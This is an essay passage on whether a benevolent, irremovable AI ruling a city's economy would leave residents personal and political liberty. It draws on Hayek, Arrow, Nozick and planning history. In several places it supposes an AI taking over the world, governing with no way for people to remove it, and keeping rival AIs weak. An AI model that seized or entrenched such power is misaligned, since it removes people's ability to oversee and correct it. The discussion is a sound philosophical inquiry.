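Firms began taking decisions away from local managers long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters came to decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across American private industry, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

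They fairly describe this evidence as consistent with their model, but it can't show that better information caused the change. Firms that invest heavily in computers tend to grow larger. But investors have also been buying up small businesses and merging them, which can be profitable for reasons unrelated to better information. And a large retailer still has competitors, so its growth isn't evidence that a single planner for everything would succeed.

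Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralization. Machines may continue to struggle with rare cases and with people who have unusual tastes. Even an economy run entirely by AI might need local decisions, because signals take time to travel. A message takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to steer itself. Competition law might stop firms from merging, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves.

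Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are uneasy about the result. Large firms can lobby harder, and firms that control search engines and news summaries can influence what voters hear. If AI makes people's skills less valuable, they may study less and then take less part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. They say their analysis shares the spirit of a 2023 article by the economist Daron Acemoglu on whether AI-enabled centralized control would work.

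### Knowledge that appears only when people trade

The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists and funds their projects, thinks this discussion misses the point. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while talking to a customer about extending his loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and what she remembers of him, but she couldn't list these clues if asked. She also has a reputation to lose, which makes her pay attention.

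The obvious reply to this objection is to train a model on thousands of recorded meetings. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that theory could never replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute answers that driving is mostly seeing and steering, while the bank manager has to interpret another person, and that whoever records the meetings has already decided what matters and might leave out the handshake. Both points are true of many systems, but neither limitation looks permanent. People once thought machines could not recognise faces, and a superintelligence could also record the handshake.

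A stronger argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist yet. In 1979 Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman against the wishes of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and guessed they would like something smaller. The surveys couldn't detect a desire for the Walkman because, according to the Cosmos Institute, people partly acquired that desire from seeing the product. Masala argues on similar grounds that no amount of computing power can retrieve information that doesn't exist.

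An AI could also have noticed the stereos on the beach, and might have made the same guess as Morita. But neither could have been sure that people would want a Walkman until they had the chance to buy one or keep their money. The example therefore shows that somebody had to offer the Walkman for sale, but not that the seller had to be a human being or a private company.

Gmeiner and Harper think a planning AI would tend to stop people like Morita. To keep the economy on course, it has to detect departures from the plan and correct them, and an entrepreneur is a departure from the plan. Even if the AI saw the value of a new business, it would probably take control of it as the business grew. That is a real danger if the AI cares about the plan for its own sake. A benevolent AI would care about the residents and would have every reason to let them surprise it. (Whether unplanned growth has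 a value that no planner could reproduce is a further question.)

### Could the AI run trials, simulate people or ask them?

A benevolent AI could try to get this missing knowledge in several ways.

An AI planner could put new products on sale, as Sony did with the Walkman, and see whether people bought them. It would often be wrong, as businesses are. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American firms founded in 2012 lasted five years. In their view, markets beat central planning because they correct waste quickly. An unprofitable firm has to close, while a ministry can keep a useless factory open for decades. A benevolent AI has no job or pride to protect, so it might close a failing project faster than its founder would. But the trial works only if shoppers have their own money and can refuse the product. If the AI issued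 a Walkman to every household, it would learn very little about who wanted one.

The AI could instead build simulated residents and test its plans on them. This worked on a very small scale in DeepMind's coin game, where an AI trained on simulated players found a sharing rule that real players voted for. Real economies are harder. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that a simulated stand-in has to reflect a particular person's preferences, beliefs and thinking, not just resemble people in general. A simulation of the average tram passenger, for example, would leave out details of individual passengers' lives, such as where their relatives live.

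AI models can't yet convincingly replace human traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes markets in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both propose prices. The models came less close than human traders do to the price at which supply matches demand. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town where a hundred AI agents trade for 26 simulated weeks. The program records every payment so that researchers can check whether prices, wages and wealth respond to shocks as they would in a real economy.

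A superintelligence would presumably simulate people far better than these models do. But to simulate the tram passenger accurately, it would need to know about her sister, which is the fact the simulation was supposed to supply. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, think a complete central planner would need a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person and perhaps a probe in every brain. (They have an interest in the matter, since they plan to build AI models tuned to the knowledge of individuals.) Their list may be exaggerated, but the more local knowledge the AI needs to improve the trams, the more closely it has to watch residents and the less privacy they have.

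Asking people is less intrusive. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that elections and auctions already collect scattered preferences in one place. In one kind of auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a baker thinks a day's use of a lorry is worth $120 to him. If he bids less, he could lose a lorry he could have had for $110, and if he bids more, he could end up paying $130 for it. So he does best to bid exactly $120, and the AI learns what the lorry is worth to him without needing to know how a bakery works.

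The auction produces an honest answer because the baker has to pay. If the AI only asked residents how badly they needed the tram, they could all exaggerate. Gmeiner and Harper expect people in a planned economy to give the planner false information because they would have few other ways to get ahead. They mention drivers who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use the carpool lane. A superintelligence might catch most of these drivers, but it would find it harder to prove that a resident was exaggerating how much she wanted the tram.

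Bids reflect how much money people have as well as how much they want something. A rich man may bid more for a tram to the golf club than the woman with the early shift can bid for the tram she needs to keep her job. Shalizi therefore argues that markets signal needs well only where people have roughly equal amounts to spend. The AI could make incomes more equal before holding any auctions, but it would then have to decide how equal they should be.

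These methods would take a benevolent AI much further than Hayek expected any planner to get. But all of them except simulation work by letting people make real choices with something of their own. An AI that wanted to know what residents valued would have to leave them free to buy and refuse things, and probably to change jobs. The argument from knowledge supports those freedoms well, but it gives much less support to private ownership of the lorries.

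### A planner that beat the market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a market in a computer simulation. The planner was a fairly simple program, far below a superintelligence. Each artificial world had 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner received inaccurate reports of demand, calculated what every industry would need from the others, and put essential goods first. In the market, firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices changed. The simulation then scored each system on its failures, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights.

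The planner won in every world. In the first ten, its average failure score was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading to even out prices.

Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning is superior. The planner could consult a table of what each industry needed from the others, but the firms didn't use it. In a typical world, about 41 per cent of the industries had no firms at all, so the market could hardly have supplied their goods. The simulation also assumed that the planner would never violate people's rights. It gave neither side any new products to discover, so it left out the kind of knowledge that the Walkman is supposed to illustrate.

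Nobody has yet let an AI plan a real economy. The closest example Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make the main decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop lost money, and the model made some absurd choices. That model is now old, so its failure is weak evidence about later systems. It was also running only one shop, in an economy full of market prices.

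### What the AI would have reason to leave to people

Hayek complained that some economists imagined a mind that already had all the facts, and so assumed the problem away. The idea of a benevolent AI ruler invites the same complaint. If benevolence includes judging people's good accurately, the AI has whatever knowledge it needs by definition. The Cosmos Institute objects to this kind of argument, in which one side keeps adding powers to an imaginary machine and then challenges the other to prove it impossible. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims such a machine is coming soon, but it doesn't affect the question of what would follow if one existed.

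It is also uncertain whether the classic arguments apply to an AI ruler. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which turns those arguments into axioms and proofs, covers only human planners and excludes godlike ones. A superintelligence would fall between the two. It could compute and remember far more than any ministry, but it would still have to find out private facts about people's lives, such as their family circumstances.

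If the objection holds, a benevolent AI has a strong reason to leave many decisions to the residents, because they would be better off. It would let shopkeepers choose their stock and workers choose their jobs, since they know things about their own circumstances that it doesn't. This protects a large part of personal liberty, but only while the residents have that advantage, and the AI decides when they have lost it.

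The objection can be met without giving the residents political liberty, because shopkeepers can use what they know about peppermint ice cream under a ruler they can't remove. Hayek's argument also doesn't require people to make the local decisions. If the AI put a capable machine in every café, decisions would be as local as Hayek wanted, but the café managers might have nothing left to decide. The residents would still know their own aims better than the AI, and Hayek thought only individuals could rank their own aims. But the AI could ask residents about their aims and act on the answers without letting anyone vote.

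Drago and Laine observe that governments can control a territory while badly mismanaging it, and that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well. So even if no planner can hold society's knowledge, people wouldn't necessarily stay free. This limit implies only that an AI would be making a mistake if it tried to plan everything, and that a benevolent AI that understood this wouldn't try.

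If the objection fails, the AI could run the trams, bakeries and lorries better than the residents do, and any case for leaving these to the residents would need a different reason. Perhaps people want to direct their own lives, or should share in making their laws, or should not have to live at someone else's mercy. None of these reasons depends on the AI being ignorant, so the woman with the early shift could still object to the closure even if the AI had known about her sister all along.

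## The libertarian objection that free societies grow in ways no one designs

An AI that knew about every tram passenger's relatives, and what every baker would pay for a lorry, might still not know what a resident will invent next spring or what the residents' grandchildren will want. Some libertarians think this kind of ignorance matters more than the problem raised in the previous objection, which was about using knowledge already scattered among people. This objection is about things that nobody knows yet, and about the customs, inventions and ideas that a free society keeps producing without a plan.

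### Made orders and grown orders

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek describes two ways order can arise. Someone can arrange the parts, as a general draws up troops for battle, which Hayek calls a made order, or *taxis* in Greek. Or the parts can adjust to one another until they form a pattern nobody planned, which he calls a grown order, a *kosmos* or a spontaneous order.

English grew in this way. Its speakers used to say "thou" to one person and "you" to several. In the Middle Ages they began, like the French, to address an important person as "you", as a compliment. People who were afraid of giving offence then said "you" to anyone who might be important, until "thou" sounded either intimate or rude. By about 1700 most speakers had dropped it. Nobody had decided to abolish it, and most people had only been trying to be polite. Listeners could no longer tell whether "you" meant one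 person or several, a flaw that speakers in various places have since fixed with "y'all", "youse" and "you guys". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, it makes no sense to call any language optimally efficient, though languages are well adapted to what their speakers need.

Hayek thought that morals, markets and much of the law grew without anyone designing them. Judges settle one dispute at a time, people come to rely on how earlier disputes ended, and a body of common law builds up that no legislator drafted. Gray (1982), in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, credits Michael Polanyi with applying the idea to science. Scientists choose problems in light of one another's results, and an authority that confined them to what it could already put into words would stifle them.

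An order that grows without a designer can be more complex than any one person could grasp, but whoever relies on it gives up control of the details. Hayek compares this to making a crystal. A chemist can't build one by placing the atoms, but she can create conditions in which they arrange themselves. She then knows what kind of crystal will form, but not where any particular atom will end up.

Hayek accepts that a spontaneous order could in principle rest entirely on rules that people designed. The city's AI could therefore write every law, and the way of life that developed under those laws might still be spontaneous. Hayek objects to isolated commands telling particular people what to do, because they disrupt adjustments that the commander doesn't know about.

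### Freedom for a person nobody can name

Hayek based a case for liberty on this in the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American libertarian organisation, reprinted much of it as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). Hayek argues that most of what each person gains from freedom comes from other people's use of it, often in ways that person would never have thought of. A freedom that only one person in a million will use may therefore do more for everyone else than a freedom everybody uses. No one knows who that person is, so the only way to give them the freedom is to give it to everyone. A ruler that grants only the freedoms it expects to turn out well will lose the benefits it couldn't foresee.

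Imagine that a thousand residents each want to spend $1,000 of their savings on a project that looks hopeless. The AI examines each project and correctly concludes that it will almost certainly fail. In fact 999 will fail, and one will lead to something worth $10 million to the city. If the AI blocks every project that will probably fail, the residents save $1 million and miss $10 million, so its kindness costs them $9 million. Nobody will complain, because nobody can miss a thing that was never invented. (The figures are made up.)

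A sensible AI wouldn't make this mistake. It could see that the thousand projects were worth allowing as a group, even if it expected each one to fail. It would then leave the residents alone because it knew it couldn't pick the winner, which is Hayek's reasoning. The argument is therefore a warning against an AI that trusts its own forecasts too much, and a benevolent AI could heed it.

The AI would still need some idea of the odds, which are hard to estimate. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek says that competition is useful only when nobody can predict the result, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if we knew who was going to win. He admits that this makes it impossible to measure how well competition discovers things, since we would already have to know what there was to discover. He relies instead on history, in which societies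 that used competition have discovered more than societies that didn't. That is reasonable evidence against human planners, but none of those societies had a superintelligent planner.

Hayek thinks people discover new aims as well as new means. A few people begin to care about something, and eventually most people may. In a 1958 essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019), he describes the mind as a pattern that constantly changes as people adapt to their surroundings. So an AI that supplied everything the residents now want might deprive them of occasions to want anything else. Hayek imagines a civilization that comes to a standstill because its people attempt only what they can completely predict. A kind ruler could easily take this for success, since the people never fail and are never disappointed, but they also never learn anything.

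### A ruler with better foresight

Hayek concedes that if people were omniscient, there would be little case for liberty. A superintelligence could weaken the case without being omniscient. Foreseeing an invention in full detail amounts to inventing it, so an AI with that much foresight could announce the invention today, and no person would need to work it out.

Foresight also undermines Hayek's reason for giving freedom to everyone. If the AI could tell that only 5,000 of the half-million residents would ever do anything original, it could leave those 5,000 free and direct everybody else, and the city would lose no discoveries. Hayek says that unfree majorities have benefited from free minorities, and that it is better for everyone if some people are free than if none are, though he wanted freedom for many more than a few. Anyone who thinks the other 495,000 have a claim to freedom under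 such a ruler needs a reason other than what they might discover.

There may be a limit to how much any mind can foresee. In *The Sensory Order*, a 1952 book on psychology, Hayek argues that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself, so it can't fully explain its own workings or another mind as complex as itself. He supports this by counting. If an object can have or lack each of ten features, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, and anything that sorts such objects needs 1,024 different responses. Similarly, a calculator can't display the number of sums it can do. One that shows numbers only up to 9 can add 25 different pairs of unequal whole numbers (counting zero), but it can't show 25.

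This limit doesn't prevent a superintelligence from understanding human beings. Hayek says a more complex brain might be able to explain ours, and he allows that people might build a machine that predicts what a human brain will do. To predict a city of half a million people who react to one another, an AI would have to be far more complex than any one of their brains, but the argument doesn't rule that out.

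The limit does apply if the city contains the AI as well. The residents' actions depend partly on the AI's, so it could predict them fully only if it could predict itself. It would have the same difficulty predicting any other AI as complex as itself. If Ruth asks a powerful AI of her own where to open her next restaurant, the ruling AI has to predict what hers will tell her. Gray similarly concludes from Hayek's later work that any intelligence directing a society would follow rules it didn't know about, so it couldn't step outside the society and redesign the whole of it.

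If this is right, residents become harder to predict as their own AIs improve. An AI ruler would then have a reason to keep all other AIs weak if it wanted perfect foresight, but a reason to let them grow stronger if it wanted new discoveries.

But a planner rarely needs a full explanation. Hayek distinguishes between knowing the principle by which waves form and predicting the shape of a particular wave, and rough knowledge of the principle is often enough to build a harbour. Similarly, the AI might foresee 99 of every 100 discoveries and still be unable to explain itself. A libertarian would then have to defend everyone's freedom for the sake of the one remaining discovery, which might be the most important of all or might be trivial.

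### When growth goes wrong

For centuries European gentlemen fought duels over insults. Many of them thought the custom was stupid, but a man who refused a challenge could be disgraced, so hardly anyone dared to be the first to stop. No one had designed duelling, but it was cruel and hard to end, and kings banned it repeatedly without much success. An AI that could enforce a ban would have helped the gentlemen themselves.

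Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, warned against admiring customs just because nobody designed them. The political theorist Norman Barry reports in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* that Menger judged a law by its usefulness, not its origin. Menger thought that common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often put it right. A contributor to Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, finds Hayek's description of made orders useful but objects to his general preference for grown ones. But Barry notes that Hayek didn't expect a grown order to correct itself completely, and accepted a government that enforced rules and passed some legislation.

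Discoveries can also do harm. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that innovation is a mixed blessing because nobody can predict its consequences, which is also why Hayek valued it. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and nobody realised for more than forty years that they could destroy the ozone layer. If one of the thousand hopeless projects did $20 million of damage, trying them all would leave the residents $11 million worse off. Hayek acknowledged that experiments could go badly even for the majority, but he trusted that freedom would do more good than harm. That trust becomes harder to justify as the tools available to one person in a million become more powerful.

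The growth of societies does not tend towards liberty either. Hayek believed that successful customs spread because other people copy them, and Gray explains that success here ultimately means population growth. A society that obeyed an AI might be healthier, richer and more populous than its free neighbours, and they might copy it. According to Gray, critics complain that Hayek's theory requires blind submission to whatever an unplanned process produces. Gray replies that spontaneous order is a value-free idea that explains how societies work without implying that the results are good. That is a good reply, but libertarians then need some other reason to prefer free societies.

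### An AI as gardener

A designer can leave room for growth. A gardener chooses, waters and shelters the beds but doesn't control how each rose opens. Similarly, the AI could write general rules, give people money and land for experiments, and step in only against duels and dangerous chemicals.

Hayek also gives the AI a selfish reason to do this. He argues that if one mind organised everything in a society, both the society and the mind would become primitive. No one else could act on their own decisions and learn from the results, so the ruling mind would have only its own experience to draw on. An AI might avoid this by running many different systems that disagreed with one another, but it would then be using resources to imitate a free society when it already had one.

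An order can be spontaneous even if an AI permits it, watches it and can end it, just as a crystal has still grown if the chemist watches it form and could throw it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every society is spontaneous to some degree, even a dictatorship. As long as the AI leaves the details to the residents, their customs are their own work.

The city's customs are less its residents' own work if the AI ends many of them. Suppose the city starts with a hundred unusual customs, and each year the AI ends a tenth of those that remain. After twenty years about twelve will be left, and they will be the ones the AI liked best. The AI could have the same effect without ending anything, because people who wanted to start an odd school or a new religion would guess what it was likely to allow and drop any plans they thought it would stop. It could reduce the guessing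 by announcing that it would stop only experiments that put lives at risk, and then keeping its word.

Hayek's test was whether people could try alternatives or one agency had the exclusive right and power to stop them. An AI that no one can remove always has that power. If it hardly ever used the power, residents might go on experimenting much as they would without the AI, and a libertarian could be fairly content. A republican would still object because the residents would be dominated, however many inventions and new customs they produced.

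### What discovery has to do with voting

A benevolent AI therefore has a good reason to give residents wide personal liberty, including the liberty to do things it considers pointless. On this argument, it has hardly any direct reason to give them a vote. Hayek thought majorities were bad at discovery too, since they can agree only on what some people have already tried. In his lecture he warns that discovery will fail if the majority can stop the few from experimenting. An elected council that had to approve each of the thousand hopeless projects would probably reject them all. An AI that overruled the council to protect an eccentric inventor would serve Hayek's purpose while reducing the residents' political liberty.

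An indirect reason is that people also discover better ways of governing by trying them. When Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, nobody could be sure how it would work, and many other countries later copied it. Hayek counted rivalry between differently organised groups as a form of competition. But an irremovable AI would allow experiments with everything except its own position. It could let one district elect a council, but if that district turned out to be better governed than the rest of the city, other districts would need the AI's consent to do the same.

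Residents might also notice before the AI did that it was stopping too many projects. Its records would show the accidents it had prevented but not the inventions, so it could believe for years that its caution had done no harm. People whose projects it had stopped would be more likely to suspect otherwise, but unless they had some power over the AI, they could only ask it to reconsider.

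## Whether planning an economy forces a government to plan lives

The city's AI runs the trams and clinics but leaves most businesses to their owners. It could go further and plan the whole economy, deciding how many flats, loaves and pianos the city makes and who makes them. In the 1930s and 1940s many socialists in Britain and America hoped that a democratic government could do this and still leave people free to live as they liked. Hayek wrote *The Road to Serfdom* to persuade them that it couldn't. His political argument is that planners would end up planning people's lives even if they could do the calculations.

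### Hayek's argument in six steps

| Step | What it rests on | Would a benevolent superintelligence change this? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A plan for the whole economy needs a ranking of everyone's aims | Scarcity | No |
| 2. Free people don't share such a ranking | Real disagreement, and ignorance of one another's needs | It would remove only the ignorance |
| 3. Parliament can't agree on a plan, so it hands the job to experts | Disagreement, and impatience with parliament | It would remove the impatience but not the disagreement |
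| 4. The experts impose their own ranking, using their discretion | Disagreement, and ignorance of what will happen next | It would still have to impose a ranking |
| 5. They use propaganda and force on people who resist, and ruthless people take over | Impatient or corrupt officials | Probably |
| 6. Whoever controls the means controls which aims people can pursue | One planner's control of all supplies | No |

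A planner has to decide, for instance, whether children should get more milk or farm workers better pay. Hayek says that to settle all such questions, the planner would need a complete scale of values that ranks every want of every person. Nobody needs such a scale in a market, where a man can spend his wages on pigeons without persuading anyone that they matter more than curtains. But a plan requires agreement about what matters more, so a whole people may vote for planning and then fail to agree on any plan. Hayek compares them to a group who commit to travelling together before agreeing where to go.

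Parliament can't easily compromise on a plan, because each part depends on the rest. A member who adds a thousand flats takes the bricks from someone else's school. Hayek thinks voters then lose patience and want experts to take over. When the experts settle what seem to be technical details, they are also choosing between people's aims. If parliament objects to part of the plan, the experts can reply that the whole plan depends on it. The city has already reached this point, since its residents have no council.

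According to *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010), Hayek's final worry is that decent people dislike making decisions that could hurt millions, so the power goes to people who don't mind. The planners also need everyone to work hard for the plan, so they treat doubt as sabotage. Hayek reports that one totalitarian government told its chess players to give up "chess for the sake of chess". These dangers come from the planners' characters and their dependence on other people's work. A benevolent AI has no desire for power, and if machines do the work, it doesn't need residents to believe in the plan.

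William Beveridge, the economist who later helped design the British welfare state, made a similar assumption about human planners. In a 1936 lecture discussed in *The Socialists' Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom* (Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, 2025), he described socialism as if all-knowing and benevolent people would run it. He admitted that he hadn't considered what sort of authority it would need, or how that authority might affect citizens' lives. He added that in real life a less efficient machine might be better if it could withstand fools and knaves. The city's AI is competent and benevolent, but its effect on citizens' lives is still in question.

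### What a planner of everything controls

Lena, a resident, wants to repair accordions. In a market economy, she can rent a cheap room, accept a low income and hope for customers. If the AI plans the whole economy, she needs a room, tools and reeds that only the AI can supply. It might well supply them, but first she has to say what she wants them for and get its approval.

Hayek thought that planners who control economic matters also control other parts of people's lives, because people hardly ever want money for its own sake. If Lena's income falls by a tenth, she can give up restaurants and keep the workshop, but if the AI chooses what to cut, it decides which of her wants matters least. Even economic controls that look dull can restrict other freedoms. *The Road to Serfdom* points out that a government which controls foreign currency can stop people from travelling or buying foreign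 books. It also describes how central European governments oppressed minorities by regulating the industries those minorities worked in, without breaking the laws that protected minority rights.

An AI might avoid some of this. Human planners need workers, so Hayek expected them to control who entered each trade, or at least what each job paid. An AI with enough machines could pay Lena an unconditional income, produce whatever people chose to buy, and let her repair accordions all day. She would still depend on it for all her food. Hayek repeats a remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means death by slow starvation, though a benevolent AI wouldn't starve anyone. Control of the means gives a planner the power to direct people's lives, and a republican would object to that power alone, but the planner doesn't have to use it.

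### Why better information doesn't settle disagreement

Suppose the AI has enough materials for one large project in the next five years, and only three residents, who rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Trams | Housing | Parks |
| Omar | Housing | Parks | Trams |
| Piet | Parks | Trams | Housing |

Ruth and Piet prefer trams to housing, Ruth and Omar prefer housing to parks, and Omar and Piet prefer parks to trams. Whichever of these the AI builds, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

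The AI could hold two votes, first between two of the projects and then between the winner and the third. But the project left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the first vote is between trams and housing, trams win and then lose to parks. If it is between housing and parks, housing wins and then loses to trams. The AI would therefore choose the result by choosing the order. Better information about people's rankings won't help, because the AI already knows them perfectly.

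In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of people rank three or more options, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

- Whatever rankings people have, the group's ranking must be consistent. If it puts trams above housing and housing above parks, it must put trams above parks.
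- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must too.
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences may prevail every time, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions.

The theorem applies to an elected council as much as to an AI, and to choosing general rules as well as plans. Majority voting can still avoid cycles in some cases. If the residents disagreed only about how much to spend on trams, and each preferred amounts closer to their own favourite, the middle resident's favourite would beat every other amount. Hayek's remedy was to reduce the number of questions on which people have to agree, whereas a plan for everything increases that number.

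A superintelligence might get around the theorem, because Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings and ignores how strongly they feel. The AI might learn, for example, that trams matter enormously to Ruth while Piet is almost indifferent. But it would still have to decide how to weigh a large gain to Ruth against a small loss to Piet, and knowing more about how much each of them wants trams wouldn't settle that. In the earlier example about opening hours, Harsanyi's method and Rawls's led to different rules from the same complete figures.

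Berlin thought that values could conflict even within one well-informed person. Towards the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argues that people have many ultimate aims, that some exclude others, and that no common measure settles every choice between them. Liberty may conflict with equality, or justice with mercy. A judge who learns more about a thief may decide to be merciful, but the victim may still get less justice than he is owed.

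If Berlin is right, an AI could judge everyone's good accurately and still find several defensible plans, none of them best. Some philosophers reply that people can compare values reasonably without a common unit, and many comparisons are easy, such as whether to save a hospital or a flower bed from a fire. But Berlin's claim holds even if only some comparisons are hard, and a plan for a whole economy would presumably involve many hard ones.

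### A different plan for every resident

The best reply on the AI's behalf is that it wouldn't need one ranking for everyone. Hayek expected planners to sort people into a few interchangeable categories and ignore smaller differences, because otherwise the job would be unmanageable. A superintelligence could account for those differences. It could give Lena her reeds, Piet a soundproof bedroom and Ruth a better oven without needing them to agree on whether music matters more than sleep. If it gave them equal budgets and let them choose, it would have to impose fewer of its own values than a planner who gave them all the same things.

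But the AI can't tailor everything. A flood wall has one height, and a tram runs past the houses of people who hate trams as well as those who ride them. Laws also have to apply to everyone. If Omar thinks parents may keep their children out of school and Piet thinks the children have a right to go, the AI can't satisfy both. Someone also has to decide who may settle in the city and whether newcomers get a budget. Even equal budgets require a decision, since Lena may think disabled residents should get more.

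Democratic governments already decide most of these matters, and deciding them isn't the same as planning lives. The AI could decide them and still leave Lena alone with her accordions. But she would lose her share in the decisions, and tailored goods can't replace that.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter-million dollars

Suppose the residents did agree on equal budgets. Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a government couldn't keep the budgets equal without constantly interfering in people's lives. His example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. In one season a million people come to watch him, and he earns $250,000. The fans had a right to their money under the equal distribution, and they chose to spend it on him. To restore equality, the government must either stop them from buying tickets or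 take the money back, and it will have to do so again whenever people willingly pay for something they like.

Rawls, among others, gave the standard reply that a tax under general rules doesn't direct anyone's life. If everyone pays 40 per cent of any income above $50,000, and Chamberlain has no other income, he pays $80,000 and keeps $170,000. He knew the rate before he signed, and nobody has told him to play or his fans to stay at home. Nozick compares taxes on earnings to forced labour, because the taxpayer works some hours for other people's purposes. But Chamberlain can change jobs or choose to earn less, which a forced labourer can't do.

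This reply works because the tax allows inequality, leaving Chamberlain much richer than his fans. A government that insisted on exact equality would still face Nozick's objection. Human governments could never track every 25 cents, but an AI that processed every payment could restore equal holdings each night. Residents then couldn't save up or give each other anything that lasted.

### The case for democratic planning

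Two of Hayek's colleagues at the London School of Economics published replies in 1945. In *Freedom under Planning*, the social scientist Barbara Wootton defined freedom as the ability to do what you want, and planning as a public authority's conscious choice of economic priorities, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf*. On those definitions, planning can give people some freedoms while taking others away, so she considers where planning and freedom conflict. A government can prioritize houses over cars without deciding what anyone reads. Her definition of freedom is broader than personal liberty, though, because it includes having the means to act. A new tram might increase freedom in this sense even if nobody had been stopping people from travelling.

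Benzecry and colleagues note that Wootton also believed planners could leave firms in private hands and direct their owners. Lena could then rent a room from someone other than the planner. The hardest conflict was over wages. The Harvard Crimson observes that planned production means planned wages, which would leave trade unions with little to bargain about.

The economist Evan Durbin, a newly elected Labour member of parliament, replied to Hayek in the *Economic Journal*. He agreed that only "dictatorship and terror" could impose a comprehensive plan on production, consumption and jobs. But he thought Hayek had misunderstood what British socialists meant by planning. They wanted the government to make economic decisions with the whole economy in view and to revise them as conditions changed. He also thought that democracy depended on habits of tolerance and self-restraint that Germany had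 lacked, so German history was a poor guide to Britain's future.

Other socialists had come close to Hayek's view. Oskar Lange, who had argued with Hayek about prices, and Abba Lerner, Hayek's former student, wrote in 1944 that people must be free to choose their own jobs and purchases, or administrators would have "control over the most personal and intimate aspects of human life".

But some supporters of planning did want it to spread beyond the economy. Benzecry and colleagues cite Eduard Lindeman, who in 1937 argued for extending it to education, art, recreation and religion, and Findlay MacKenzie, who suggested that economic planning might be "only a prelude to cultural planning". Because planners had different ambitions, it is hard to believe that economic planning must always spread. Wootton and Durbin expected democratic politics to limit it, but the city's residents have no democratic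 politics.

### What happened when governments planned

Hayek's critics could soon point to Britain as a counterexample. A contributor to The Spectator (1944) had argued that Britain could make great changes through compromise and consent. The Labour government elected in 1945 nationalised the coal mines, railways and electricity supply, and kept many wartime controls. In 1947 it brought back a limited power to direct workers into particular jobs, as Hayek had feared, but it used the power on very few people and gave it up in 1950. It lost an election the following year and left office.

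*The Road to Serfdom* claims that by directly controlling 53 per cent of the national income in 1928, German authorities indirectly controlled almost the whole of economic life. In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that he was still waiting for the Scandinavians to lose their liberties. Swedish public spending went on to pass half of national output in the 1970s and reached about two-thirds in the early 1990s, while Swedes kept their free elections and free press. The comparison with Germany isn't exact, because much of the Swedish money went on pensions and benefits, which people could spend as they liked. But it counts against treating half of national income as the point at which public spending endangers liberty.

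Caldwell replies that Hayek was arguing in his book against state ownership of the means of production, and that no western European country adopted a comprehensive plan. He thinks the Soviet Union, its allies in eastern Europe, Cuba and North Korea are better evidence. They all had full planning and suppressed political and personal freedom. But he concedes that none of them reached full planning through a democratic vote. A proper test would need a democracy that voted for full planning, and no democracy has done so.

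So planning may not have caused the oppression. Lenin's government dissolved an elected assembly in January 1918, ten years before the first five-year plan. *Hayek's Slippery Slope*, in The National Interest, recounts a similar argument from the economist Arthur Pigou's 1944 review of Hayek. Pigou argued that Hitler and Mussolini used central planning as a means of tyranny, but that it had not made them tyrants.

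Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, tested the claim, associated with Hayek and the American economist Milton Friedman, that a society with a high level of political freedom must also have a high level of economic freedom. They looked for exceptions in data on up to 123 countries, going back as far as 1970. They found relatively few and concluded that the hypothesis holds up fairly well.

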